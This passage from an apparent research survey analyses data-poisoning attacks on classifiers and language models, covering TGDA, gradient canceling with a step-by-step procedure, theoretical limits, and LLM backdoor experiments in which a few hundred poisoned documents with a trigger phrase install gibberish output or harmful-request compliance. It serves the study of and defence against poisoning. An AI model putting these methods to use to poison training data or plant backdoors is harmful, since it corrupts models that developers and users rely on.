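The attack was much weaker on the convolutional network. Adding 10 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones of the digits 1, 5 and 6 raised the network's error slightly, but not significantly. The same attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Zhao and colleagues credit this work with showing that gradient-based poison can influence deep models, but the evidence for that comes from the ten-neuron network, and the test on a deeper one was closer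 to a failure.

The attack is also slow, because it optimises one sample at a time and each improvement requires another training run. Lu and colleagues used a training split of 42,000 MNIST images, so poisoning 3% of it means making 1,260 samples this way.

### The min-max simplification

A different approach removes the nesting by giving both sides the same loss. The attacker maximises the victim's training loss instead of the loss on validation data:

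maximise over P, minimise over w: L(S ∪ P, w).

The poisoned samples now appear directly in the attacker's objective, so the attacker can compute its gradient with respect to them without differentiating through training. For convex models such as SVMs, the attacker can also swap the order of the two operations. The attacker then repeatedly finds the permitted sample with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the training data and updates the model. Lu and colleagues attribute this method to a 2017 paper by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang.

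The simplification assumes that poison with a high training loss also harms the model on clean data. In the worked example, this is nearly true. The combined training loss is highest at x = 5, where the slope is 0, so the min-max attacker misses the best point but still does most of the possible damage.

In a flexible model the assumption can fail completely. A poisoned sample that the model can't fit raises the total loss through its own high loss, but predictions on clean inputs may stay the same. Lu and colleagues ran their attack with separate losses and then with a shared loss. The attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 2.79 points with separate losses, but by only 0.02 with a shared loss. With the shared loss, a convolutional network became 0.42 points more accurate than without poison.

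In an improved version, the attacker first picks target parameters, the weights of a bad model they want training to produce, and then accepts only poisoned samples with a low loss under those weights. The poison then pulls the victim's model towards the bad one. To find target parameters, the attacker usually trains a model on many flipped labels. This works for linear models but not for neural networks, which stay accurate even with many mislabelled samples added, so the attacker has no bad model to aim for.

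### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues went back to separate losses with total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), an optimisation method from the 1970s. It evaluates the formula from implicit differentiation, −gH⁻¹M, at the victim's current weights, without waiting for training to finish. The attacker takes one step up this gradient, a simulated victim takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data, and the cycle repeats. Conjugate gradient is used to compute the product with the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹.

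They also had the attacker optimise the weights of a generator, a network that redraws the images, instead of adjusting each poisoned image separately. One update therefore improves thousands of images at once, and the running time doesn't grow with ε. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used a generator to produce poison faster.

Both the generator and the simulated victim are pretrained on clean data, and the damage is measured on a new victim trained from scratch. Skipping the generator's pretraining reduced the drop on the MNIST convolutional network from 1.11 to 0.41 points.

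The order of play matters as well. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads in TGDA. When the victim led instead, the drop on the same network was only 0.47 points.

TGDA relies on the current weights being close enough to a minimum for the formula to be valid, and on conjugate gradient estimating the effect of H⁻¹ well. It also takes a lot of computation on large networks. Attacking ResNet-18 required splitting the data into eight parts and running the attack separately on eight GPUs.

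### The 2022 comparison

Lu and colleagues compared these attacks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets at ε = 3%. The first table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points on MNIST.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network | Hours for convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
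| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |

All the optimised attacks did about equally well on logistic regression, but only TGDA had much effect on the neural networks. The back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours (about 90 days) to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. It had worked far better on small subsets of MNIST, and, like the SVM attack, it weakens as the training set grows.

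The back-gradient attack was too slow to run on CIFAR-10, so the researchers used MetaPoison, which unrolls two training steps and averages the gradient over 24 models.

| Attack | Convolutional network | Hours | ResNet-18 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 0.45 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| MetaPoison | 1.13 | 35 | 2.05 | 108 |
| TGDA | 4.29 | 42 | 5.54 | 162 |

Some of the drops in the paper differ by up to 0.2 points from the accuracies printed beside them, which doesn't affect the ranking.

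TGDA passes the added-error test on CIFAR-10, where both accuracy drops exceed 3 points, but fails it on all three MNIST models. The MNIST result still matters to the victim, because the convolutional network's error more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98%. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's error roughly doubled, from about 5% to 10.6%.

Neither baseline on CIFAR-10 was very strong. MetaPoison was designed for targeted attacks, and the label flips used a fixed rule, replacing the label y with 10 − y, which leaves label 5 unchanged. The tables are therefore little evidence of how TGDA compares with carefully chosen flips.

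TGDA didn't always find the most harmful poison either. Poison optimised against the MNIST convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 from poison optimised against logistic regression itself. Poison optimised against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points.

In 2022, Cinà and colleagues still considered it an open question whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practice. TGDA achieved a measurable drop in accuracy with 3% poison, for an attacker who had the victim's data and model and several days of computing time.

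### Stronger attacks from better curvature estimates

More recent work suggests that part of the networks' apparent resistance came from poor estimates of H⁻¹. Attackers usually run only a few steps of conjugate gradient, but it needs many when the training loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, as is common in neural networks.

Liao and colleagues approximated the Hessian with KFAC, which ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices. A layer with 200 inputs and 100 outputs has 20,000 weights, so its part of the Hessian has 400 million entries. KFAC stores one 200 × 200 matrix and one 100 × 100 matrix, or 50,000 entries.

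On linear regression with 500 weights and 100 data points, KFAC's estimate of the inverse had a relative error of 0.8%, compared with 7.8% for ten steps of conjugate gradient and 30% for three. This test favours KFAC, because its approximation is exact for linear regression apart from random sampling error. The approximation has no such guarantee for deep networks, but the attacks did improve. The table gives accuracy drops at ε = 3%, averaged over five runs. BOME avoids second derivatives by turning the nested problem into a single constrained problem.

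| Model and dataset | Label flip | BOME | TGDA | TGDA with KFAC | Hours without and with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.52 | 2.22 | 2.78 | 5.40 | 0.7 and 0.4 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 0.05 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 3.99 | 7.3 and 3.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 2.15 | 2.04 | 3.44 | 21.5 and 6.2 |

With KFAC, the attack passes the added-error test on all three models and takes less time. The drop on the small MNIST network is over 2.5 times the 2022 figure, so the search method, not the network, limited the earlier result.

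The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. The original TGDA paper reported a drop of 4.29 points for a network with the same brief description, which is more than KFAC achieved in the 2026 paper. The clean accuracies also differ (69.4% in 2022 and 64.3% in 2026), so the two experiments evidently used different settings. The comparison within the 2026 paper is sound, but it doesn't establish a new record on CIFAR-10.

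Liao and colleagues also describe a generator that starts from random noise, whereas the 2022 generator redrew training images. They don't report how natural the stronger poison looks. If it is easy to recognise, a victim who inspects the data might remove it.

The nested problem becomes smaller when the victim trains only a final layer on top of a frozen pretrained network, because the Hessian then covers only that layer's weights. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) adapts TGDA to this case. Other attacks start from a chosen bad model and look for samples that would make training stop there. One of them, gradient canceling, has produced larger accuracy drops than TGDA.

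### Can a simple rule do as well?

Most of the computation in all these methods goes into predicting how the poisoned samples will change the victim's trained model. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue that this prediction is unnecessary for linear classifiers. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, places samples where one class is densest and labels them as another class.

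The attacker picks a class and takes a few random examples of it from their own data. They blend these into a new image, adjusting the proportions to make it as typical of the class as possible, as measured by its average closeness to the examples they hold. Then they add it to the training set under the wrong label. A straight boundary can't separate typical 4s, for example, from near-identical images labelled "0", so it misclassifies some of them.

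The attacker doesn't need the victim's training set or a trained model. Blending also leaves far fewer numbers to optimise. For MNIST, 15 proportions were enough instead of 784 pixels, and for CIFAR-10, 30 were enough instead of 3,072 colour values.

Cinà and colleagues compared BetaPoisoning with bilevel attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, using pairs of classes. The attacks did similar damage, though BetaPoisoning sometimes did more when the victim was weakly regularised. The table gives the average time in seconds to produce the samples for a 20% poisoned share (100 for MNIST and 75 for CIFAR-10) against strongly regularised victims.

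| Victim and classes | Bilevel attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST 4 and 0 | 123 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST 4 and 0 | 261 | 11 |
| SVM, CIFAR-10 frog and ship | 116 | 7 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 frog and ship | 16,851 | 9 |

In the last row, the bilevel attack took more than four and a half hours and BetaPoisoning took nine seconds.

This is a strong objection to the bilevel search methods of the time, at least for linear models, but a weaker one to the bilevel formulation itself. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the most harmful position for a poisoned point is far from the one BetaPoisoning chooses. The rule matched what a local search found, which may be much less harmful than the worst case. The training sets also had only 300 or 400 images, and a poisoned share of 20% is much larger than the 3% ratio in the TGDA experiments. With fewer poisoned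 samples, choosing each one carefully could matter more.

The rule also depends on the victim's decision boundary being linear, and Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear classifiers to future work. The rule may not carry over to them, since deep networks tolerate simple label flips.

For unlearnable examples, however, a simpler method also outperforms bilevel optimisation on deep networks. Liao and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image by up to 25/255 and trained ResNet-18 on the result. Their best bilevel method took 3.8 hours and reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 42.3%. Error-minimising noise, which does not use the loss on clean validation data, reduced it to 32.7% in under half an hour.

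## Whether the number or the share of poisoned samples decides

A set of 250 poisoned samples makes up 2.5% of a training set of 10,000 but only 0.0025% of a training set of 10 million. If the damage depends on this share, called the poisoning ratio, a developer can dilute the poison by collecting more clean data. If it depends on the number of poisoned samples, large models may be easier to attack than small ones, because their bigger training sets give the attacker more places to plant the same 250 samples.

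Theory and most measurements suggest that the share of poisoned samples, rather than their number, determines how much a model's general accuracy falls. The evidence that the number matters more comes from backdoors in language models, which clean data counteracts much less.

### Averages and dilution

Training minimises an average, and at a poisoned share λ that average is

(1 − λ) × (mean loss on clean samples) + λ × (mean loss on poisoned samples).

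For a given ε, the size of the training set doesn't change the relative weight of the clean and poisoned samples. At ε = 2.5%, the clean samples have 40 times the weight of the poisoned ones. At ε = 0.0025%, they have 40,000 times the weight, so a change that raises the clean loss will raise the total loss too unless it lowers the poisoned loss by at least 40,000 times as much.

Adding clean data may not dilute the poison if poisoned samples can take any value. An attacker can raise the average of 10 million numbers by 1 by adding a single number about 10 million above that average. Least-squares regression has the same weakness. In image classification, pixel values and class labels have fixed ranges, so an attacker cannot use such extreme values.

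### The Kearns–Li limit

Kearns and Li asked how much corruption any learning method could tolerate in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their model, an adversary controls each training sample with probability λ and can replace the samples it controls with anything. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state.

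In the original version, the learner receives positive and negative examples from separate sources. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simpler proof with a single source. The proof needs only two inputs: u, which is common, and v, which is rare and makes up a fraction p of the honest data. Everyone knows that u has the label 1. Rule A gives v the label 1 and rule B gives it the label 0, and the learner has to work out which rule is correct. Whenever the adversary controls a sample, they supply v with the wrong label.

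| Sample | Share of the training data |
|---|---|
| u with label 1 | (1 − λ)(1 − p) |
| v with its correct label | (1 − λ)p |
| v with the wrong label | λ |

The two labels of v are equally common when (1 − λ)p = λ, which means

p = λ / (1 − λ).

The training data then looks the same whether A or B is correct. Whichever one a learner chooses, it will misclassify v every time if the other is correct. So no learner can guarantee an error below λ/(1 − λ).

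At λ = 3%, this limit is 3.09%. A set of 10,000 samples would contain about 300 copies of v with the right label and 300 with the wrong one. A set of 10 million would contain about 300,000 of each, so the learner would face a tie at either size.

Since λ/(1 − λ) = ε, the limit equals the threshold in the added-error test. Real attacks can exceed this limit because ordinary training isn't the best possible defence. With 250 added samples, the limit is 2.5% for the set of 10,000 (25,000 errors per million test inputs) and 0.0025% for the set of 10 million (25 errors per million).

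This is a worst case. The proof assumes a rare input with exactly the right frequency. Real datasets differ greatly in how easy they are to poison, and may not contain such an input. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A model that guessed at random each time it received v would be wrong on v half the time, giving an overall error of about 1.55%. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that randomised rules can do better than the limit.

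Theory also supports dilution, since the worst possible damage shrinks with the share of poisoned samples, λ. With enough data and unlimited computing time, a learner can find the rule that agrees with the most training labels. Blanc and colleagues point out that, for any class of rules learnable from clean data, this rule's error is at most a constant multiple of λ. These results apply directly to indiscriminate poisoning because, as *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) observes, the classic work considers only attackers who want to raise the overall error rate.

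### When the attacker chooses which labels to flip

In the Kearns–Li model, chance decides which samples the adversary controls. An attacker who can choose them may need only about half as many.

Diochnos shows this with inputs that are strings of n zeros and ones, all equally likely. The correct label depends only on how many ones a string contains, so the strings fall into n + 1 groups. The victim uses empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Here that rule gives each group its majority label.

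Suppose the victim tolerates an error of up to 10%. The attacker picks groups that together contain slightly more than 10% of all strings and flips just over half of the labels in each group. This corrupts slightly more than 5% of the training labels, and the trained model misclassifies every string in those groups. In general, the attacker can exceed the tolerated error by flipping a share of the labels just above half that error.

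The factor of two has the same cause as in the earlier example with 100 cells, where each flip removed a correct vote and added a wrong one. In the Kearns–Li attack, each false copy of v only cancels an honest copy that remains in the data.

More data doesn't protect this victim. The proof requires a minimum training set size, so that every chosen group appears in the set and the extra flip needed for a majority in each group uses little of the budget.

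The attacker's choice of samples is essential. Diochnos also presents an older theorem, by Sloan, about an adversary who can change only labels, and only on samples picked by chance. Let e be the tolerated error, η an upper limit on the share of samples open to change, |H| the number of possible rules and δ the accepted chance of failure. Then empirical risk minimisation succeeds with

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (e²(1 − 2η)²)

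samples, for any η below 50%. For strings of 100 digits, with e and δ both at 5%, this comes to about 67,000 samples at η = 3% and about 1.5 million at η = 40%. Extra data can make up for even heavy corruption in this case, because the wrong labels never outnumber the right ones in any large group.

When a learner has limited computing time, an adversary who chooses which samples to corrupt can do as much harm as random corruption with far fewer than half as many samples. Blanc and colleagues constructed problems in which a fast learner copes with a given rate of random corruption, but no fast learner reaches even 51% accuracy when the adversary chooses the samples and corrupts far fewer of them. They can make the ratio between the two rates as large as they like. The problems are artificial, and the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.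 The two adversaries are essentially equivalent if the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, rather than for one fixed distribution as in these problems.

### Bigger training sets at the same share

In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested two older attacks, the gradient attack on SVMs and the back-gradient attack, on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. They kept ε at 3% and varied the size of the training set. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned images grew with it, so the share alone did not determine the damage in these tests. At this ratio, an attacker has three poisoned images for a set of 100 and about 390 for the full set of 13,007.

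One possible reason is statistical. A model trained on few clean samples is uncertain about where the boundary lies, so a small push can move it a long way. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* describes a related effect in the Kearns–Li model. To guarantee an error of at most e, the poisoned share must stay below e/(1 + e). If it is below that limit by a gap Δ, the learner needs at least on the order of

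e/Δ² + d/Δ

samples, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. For a tolerated error of 10%, the limit is a share of 9.09%. If the actual share rises from one percentage point below the limit to a tenth of a point below it, the first term grows 100 times and the second 10 times. The share determines what a learner can achieve at best, and the amount of data determines how close it can get.

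The other possible reason is that the attacks are poor at finding effective poisoned images. Both optimise one image at a time, which may work for three images but not for hundreds that have to work together. Neither Lu and colleagues' experiment nor Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's label-flip results separate the two explanations. The label flips were less effective on larger training sets against SVMs with an RBF kernel, but not against linear SVMs.

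In either case, an attack's results on 100 images are a poor guide to its effect on 60,000 images with the same share poisoned.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The Kearns–Li limit is the same for almost every learning task. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that depends on how much data the task requires. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner possible needs n clean samples to classify a certain input correctly, then no defence trained on N samples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

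If n is 1,000, the lethal dose is on the order of 10 samples in a set of 10,000, and 10,000 samples in a set of 10 million. The attacker's 250 samples would probably be more than enough in the smaller set and far too few in the larger one. So the conjecture also sets a threshold on the share, at around 1/n. At that share, a random draw of n training samples contains one poisoned sample on average, so a learner can't rely on getting n clean ones.

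Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, the learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of m random samples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input, and an attacker can hide that input's label by corrupting about 1/m of the training set. They also proved a more general result about telling two data distributions apart. If δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean samples to distinguish them. An attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing, on average, δN of the N training samples. The two-input proof uses the same idea.

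The conjecture remains unproved for most real tasks, and its unknown constant makes it hard to calculate a number from it for a particular dataset. The conjecture also assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can both add and remove samples.

The conjecture considers one test input at a time, which is its main limitation for indiscriminate poisoning. Suya and colleagues argue that it may overestimate indiscriminate attacks, because the samples that ruin one prediction may not affect another. In the memorisation task with 1,000 unrelated inputs, for example, corrupting about 0.1% of the data can ruin the prediction for one input, which adds only 0.1 percentage points of error. Ruining the predictions for a tenth of the inputs would require corrupting roughly a tenth of the data.

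Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Gao and colleagues, who found that defending against poisoning becomes possible if the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the training set. An attacker who always adds 250 samples is an extreme case.

### A near-constant number of documents

The opposing evidence comes from the experiment that inspired Poison Fountain. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models got more text, usually 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and repeated every setting with three random seeds.

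Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers had the model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations' perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

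With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but with 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

Other tests gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

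Later fine-tuning experiments support the finding but also show where it fails. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on the model Qwen3-4B that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor reliably, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. But the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so these runs are weaker evidence about very large training sets.

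*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested a wider range, with a backdoor that made models answer "Michael" in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, each run's best success rate was between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, extra clean data weakened the backdoor once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. Clean data could also help the attacker. When trained on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, Qwen3-8B gave the triggered answer at most 4% of the time, perhaps because nothing in that data taught it to treat prompts with the trigger differently from others.

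### Whether this carries over to general accuracy

It would be easy to conclude that 250 documents can also make a large language model worse at everything. That conclusion needs three assumptions.

The number of poisoned samples decides whether an attack works only if the model can learn the attacker's intended behaviour from a fixed number of them, however much clean data surrounds them. The experiments support this for simple triggered faults, over the ranges tested. Even for these faults, the number needed varied from 250 documents to about 1,000 examples, depending on the model, the behaviour and the kind of training.

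The clean data must also not contradict what the attacker is trying to teach the model. This condition holds for a rare trigger but not for ordinary inputs. If a trigger phrase appears only in poisoned documents, the model learns what follows it only from the attacker's samples, whether the training set has 10,000 samples or 10 million. But if the attacker wants to ruin the model's answers on a common kind of input that makes up 1% of the clean data, about 100 clean samples contradict the attack in the smaller set and about 100,000 in the larger one.

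| Clean training set | Clean samples of this kind | Poisoned samples | Poisoned share among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 250 | 71% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% |

The attacker easily outvotes the clean samples in the smaller set but has almost no influence in the larger one. The attacker's influence on a given prediction depends on the poisoned share of the samples that bear on it. For a trigger, that share can stay at 100% while the poisoned share of the whole training set falls towards zero. This also reconciles the backdoor results with the Kearns–Li proof, in which the adversary has to match the number of clean copies of v, because a trigger is an input with no clean copies.

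Finally, learning one thing from the poisoned samples would have to affect the model's output on most inputs. A trigger attack only requires the model to learn one response to one cue, while a general loss of accuracy requires wrong answers on many unrelated inputs. An attacker could try to teach something simple, such as "always write gibberish", but every clean document would be evidence against it.

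The results of *SilentCall* fit this explanation. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the fault. Their share determined whether the fault spread to ordinary inputs, because the clean data kept it tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the fault began to appear without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues also measured ordinary performance. They trained Pythia on five batches of only poisoned samples, followed by 995 clean batches, and compared it with the original model on eight standard language tests. No score changed by more than one percentage point. The attack did almost no damage by the usual measure of indiscriminate poisoning, but the test doesn't show what the same number of samples could do if the attacker designed them to cause general harm.

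### How much corrupted text lowers general ability

Some recent experiments measured general performance after adding much larger amounts of bad text. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that 5% random noise raised a language model's next-token prediction loss by only 0.2%. The increase was even smaller when the researchers matched the number of training iterations. Even at 20% noise, training didn't collapse, and the loss kept falling.

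In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 5% is 13 billion tokens, about 31,000 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. If the harm from noise is roughly proportional to its share, 250 documents of noise would have no measurable effect on general performance.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) varied data quality on a scale from 0.5 to 1, where 1 is clean, and measured test loss in translation and next-token prediction. The results fit a formula of the form

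loss = A/Nᵅ + E + a term for the data,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and A, α and E are constants. Quality affected only the last term, which also depends on the amount of data. A developer can therefore make up for lower quality with more text, much as extra samples make up for random label flips in Sloan's theorem. The paper suggests that language models tolerate this corruption because language is redundant, and a partly damaged passage still contains useful grammar and context.

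The loss at a given level of noise also depends on how training begins. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), a short first stage on 65 million tokens of synthetic data lowered the final loss of a one-billion-parameter model by 0.10 to 0.15 at every noise level tested. A comparable first stage on ordinary web text helped only slightly.

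All three experiments used noise or damage that nobody had optimised to cause harm. On image classifiers, chosen label flips did far more damage than the same number of random ones. The same may be true of text, where plausible code with hidden logic errors could do more damage than random tokens. The small losses from random noise are therefore better evidence about careless data collection than about a skilled attacker who controls 5% of the text.

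## The poisoning ratio needed to reach a chosen bad model

In a model-targeted attack, the attacker first picks the target parameters, the weights of a bad model, and then looks for poisoned samples that would make training converge to them. A bilevel attacker instead accepts whatever bad model the poisoned samples produce. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when suitable poisoned samples exist for a model-targeted attack and how many the attacker needs.

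This work started from the gap in damage between poisoning a model's training data and editing its weights directly. An attacker who can edit the weights can use gradient-based parameter corruption (GradPC), which searches for the most harmful change of a given size. On a convolutional network for MNIST, changing the weights by 50% of their overall size lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. TGDA, the bilevel attack from 2022, moved the same network's weights by 74% using 3% poison, but accuracy fell by only 1.11 points. Either TGDA's search was poor, or training data can't push a model in the most harmful directions.

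### When training can settle at the target

Gradient descent comes to rest where the average gradient of the training loss is zero. Let w be the target parameters. Write g(μ) for the average gradient at w over the clean training data, and g(ν) for the average gradient at w over the poisoned samples. The target is reachable at a poisoning ratio ε if the feasible set contains poisoned samples for which

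g(μ) + ε · g(ν) = 0.

A bad model fits the clean data poorly, so the clean-data gradient g(μ) is usually not zero at w, and training on clean data alone would move the parameters away from w. The poisoned samples must contribute an equal and opposite total gradient to cancel it. At ε = 3%, their average gradient must be about 33 times as large as the clean average. Whether any sample has such a large gradient depends on the loss function and the feasible set.

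In least-squares regression, with the loss written as half the squared error, a sample's gradient is (w·x − y)x, which can be arbitrarily large if the attacker can choose any input and label. In the earlier example, a line through the origin fitted to (1, 1) and (2, 2) has a slope of 1. If the attacker wants a slope of −1, the two clean points have gradients of −2 and −8 at that slope. To cancel these, the attacker can add the point (1, −11), which has a gradient of +10. Even with a million copies of each clean point, a single poisoned point at (1, −10,000,001) would be enough.

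Lu and colleagues conclude that any poisoning ratio ε above zero can push least-squares regression to any target model, as long as inputs and labels are unbounded. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this. With less poison, the poisoned samples have to lie further from the clean data.

If the poisoned points are restricted, the attacker again needs a minimum number of them. For example, if every poisoned label must be −1, each point can contribute at most 0.25 towards the 10 needed to reach a slope of −1, so the attacker needs at least 40 points. Forty copies of (0.5, −1) are enough.

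### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression has a minimum even when inputs are unbounded. Let the two labels be +1 and −1, and let t = y(w·x) be the target model's score for a sample, multiplied by its label. It is positive if the model classifies the sample correctly, and larger if the model is more confident. The inner product of the weights with the sample's gradient is

−t / (1 + eᵗ).

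Training on the sample pulls the weights towards zero if this number is positive, and pushes them outwards, making the model more confident, if it is negative. A misclassified sample can pull inwards without limit, but the outward push is at most 0.278, reached at t ≈ 1.28. Making the input more extreme doesn't strengthen the push, because the model already classifies the sample with high confidence and training on it changes the weights little.

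A bad model tends to make confident mistakes on clean data, so the clean data pull its weights inwards. The poisoned samples must push outwards by the same total amount, which gives the threshold

τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.278, 0).

Here ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is the inner product of the target parameters and the average clean gradient, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the inner product is 0.05, τ is 0.05/0.278, or 18%. With 10,000 clean samples, the attacker then needs at least 1,800 poisoned samples to reach this target, whichever samples they choose. If the inner product is negative, τ is zero, because the poison then has to pull the parameters towards zero, and a few extreme samples can do that.

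For two classes and unrestricted inputs, the threshold is exact. Lu and colleagues checked it on 200 artificial points in two dimensions, using a range of target models that misclassified every point. Their attack lowered accuracy from 100% to zero only once the poisoning ratio ε reached the threshold τ. Support vector machines have a similar threshold.

### Gradient canceling

The threshold can rule out a target, but it doesn't tell the attacker which samples to add. Gradient canceling finds them by solving

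minimise over ν: ½ ‖g(μ) + ε · g(ν)‖²,

where ν is the set of poisoned samples. If the minimum is zero, the two gradients cancel and the target is reachable.

1. The attacker uses GradPC to produce the target parameters and computes the average clean gradient there.
2. They copy a random selection of clean training images, with their labels, as the starting poison.
3. They adjust the pixel values to shrink the combined gradient, leaving the labels alone, and repeat this for up to 1,000 passes.
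4. They add the images to the training set, and the victim trains a new model from scratch.

Because the target model stays fixed, the attacker doesn't have to predict how the victim's weights will respond to every change in the poison. That prediction made bilevel attacks slow.

More harmful targets usually have a higher τ, so Lu and colleagues recommend preparing several targets of increasing strength and discarding those whose τ exceeds the budget. The attacker then runs gradient canceling on the rest and keeps the one that does the most damage on validation data. In their main tests, however, they used one target per model at every poisoning ratio, including ratios far below that target's τ. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. The second column shows the drop from directly replacing the model's parameters with the target's.

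| Victim | Target itself | TGDA, ε = 3% | Gradient canceling, ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

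At ε = 3%, gradient canceling passes the added-error test on all five models, including the three where TGDA failed. Much of the gap between poisoning and direct tampering therefore came from weak attacks.

Additional poison does less damage as ε grows. On the convolutional network, the first 3% of poison lowers accuracy by 9.55 points, or about 3.2 points for each percentage point of ε. Between 10% and 100%, each percentage point of ε reduces it by only 0.04 points. One reason is that the target model is only 24.78 points less accurate than the clean one, and at ε = 100% the attack nearly matches that drop. An attacker with that much poison could choose a worse target. When GradPC changed this network's weights by 100% instead of 50%, accuracy fell by 86.15 points. The flattening is therefore poor evidence of a general limit on the damage.

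### Damage below the threshold

Most of the harm in these tests happened at ratios too low for the attack to reach its target. How much too low depends on which version of τ is used, and Lu and colleagues report two. With ten classes, a single sample can push outwards by up to about 1.10, compared with 0.278 for two classes, so the proven minimum is roughly a quarter of what the two-class formula gives. They print the two-class values because these better predicted when their attack would come close to the target.

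| Victim | τ, two-class formula | τ, proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 115% | 29% |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 248% | 63% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 98% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 129% | 33% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 108% | 10% |

The two-class figure can't be a strict minimum for ten classes. In another test, the two-class formula gave a τ of 233% for a target logistic regression model that TGDA had produced with ε = 100%. The proven minimum for that model is about 59%.

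Even by the lower figure, ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points, 63% of what it would lose at the target, with less than a tenth of the ratio needed to reach that target. When the poisoned gradient cancels only part of the clean one, training can still stop at other bad weights, though not at the target. A developer who calculates a τ of 33% and believes that attackers control only 3% of the data can't conclude that the model is safe, because the calculation rules out one set of weights and doesn't cover the many other bad models.

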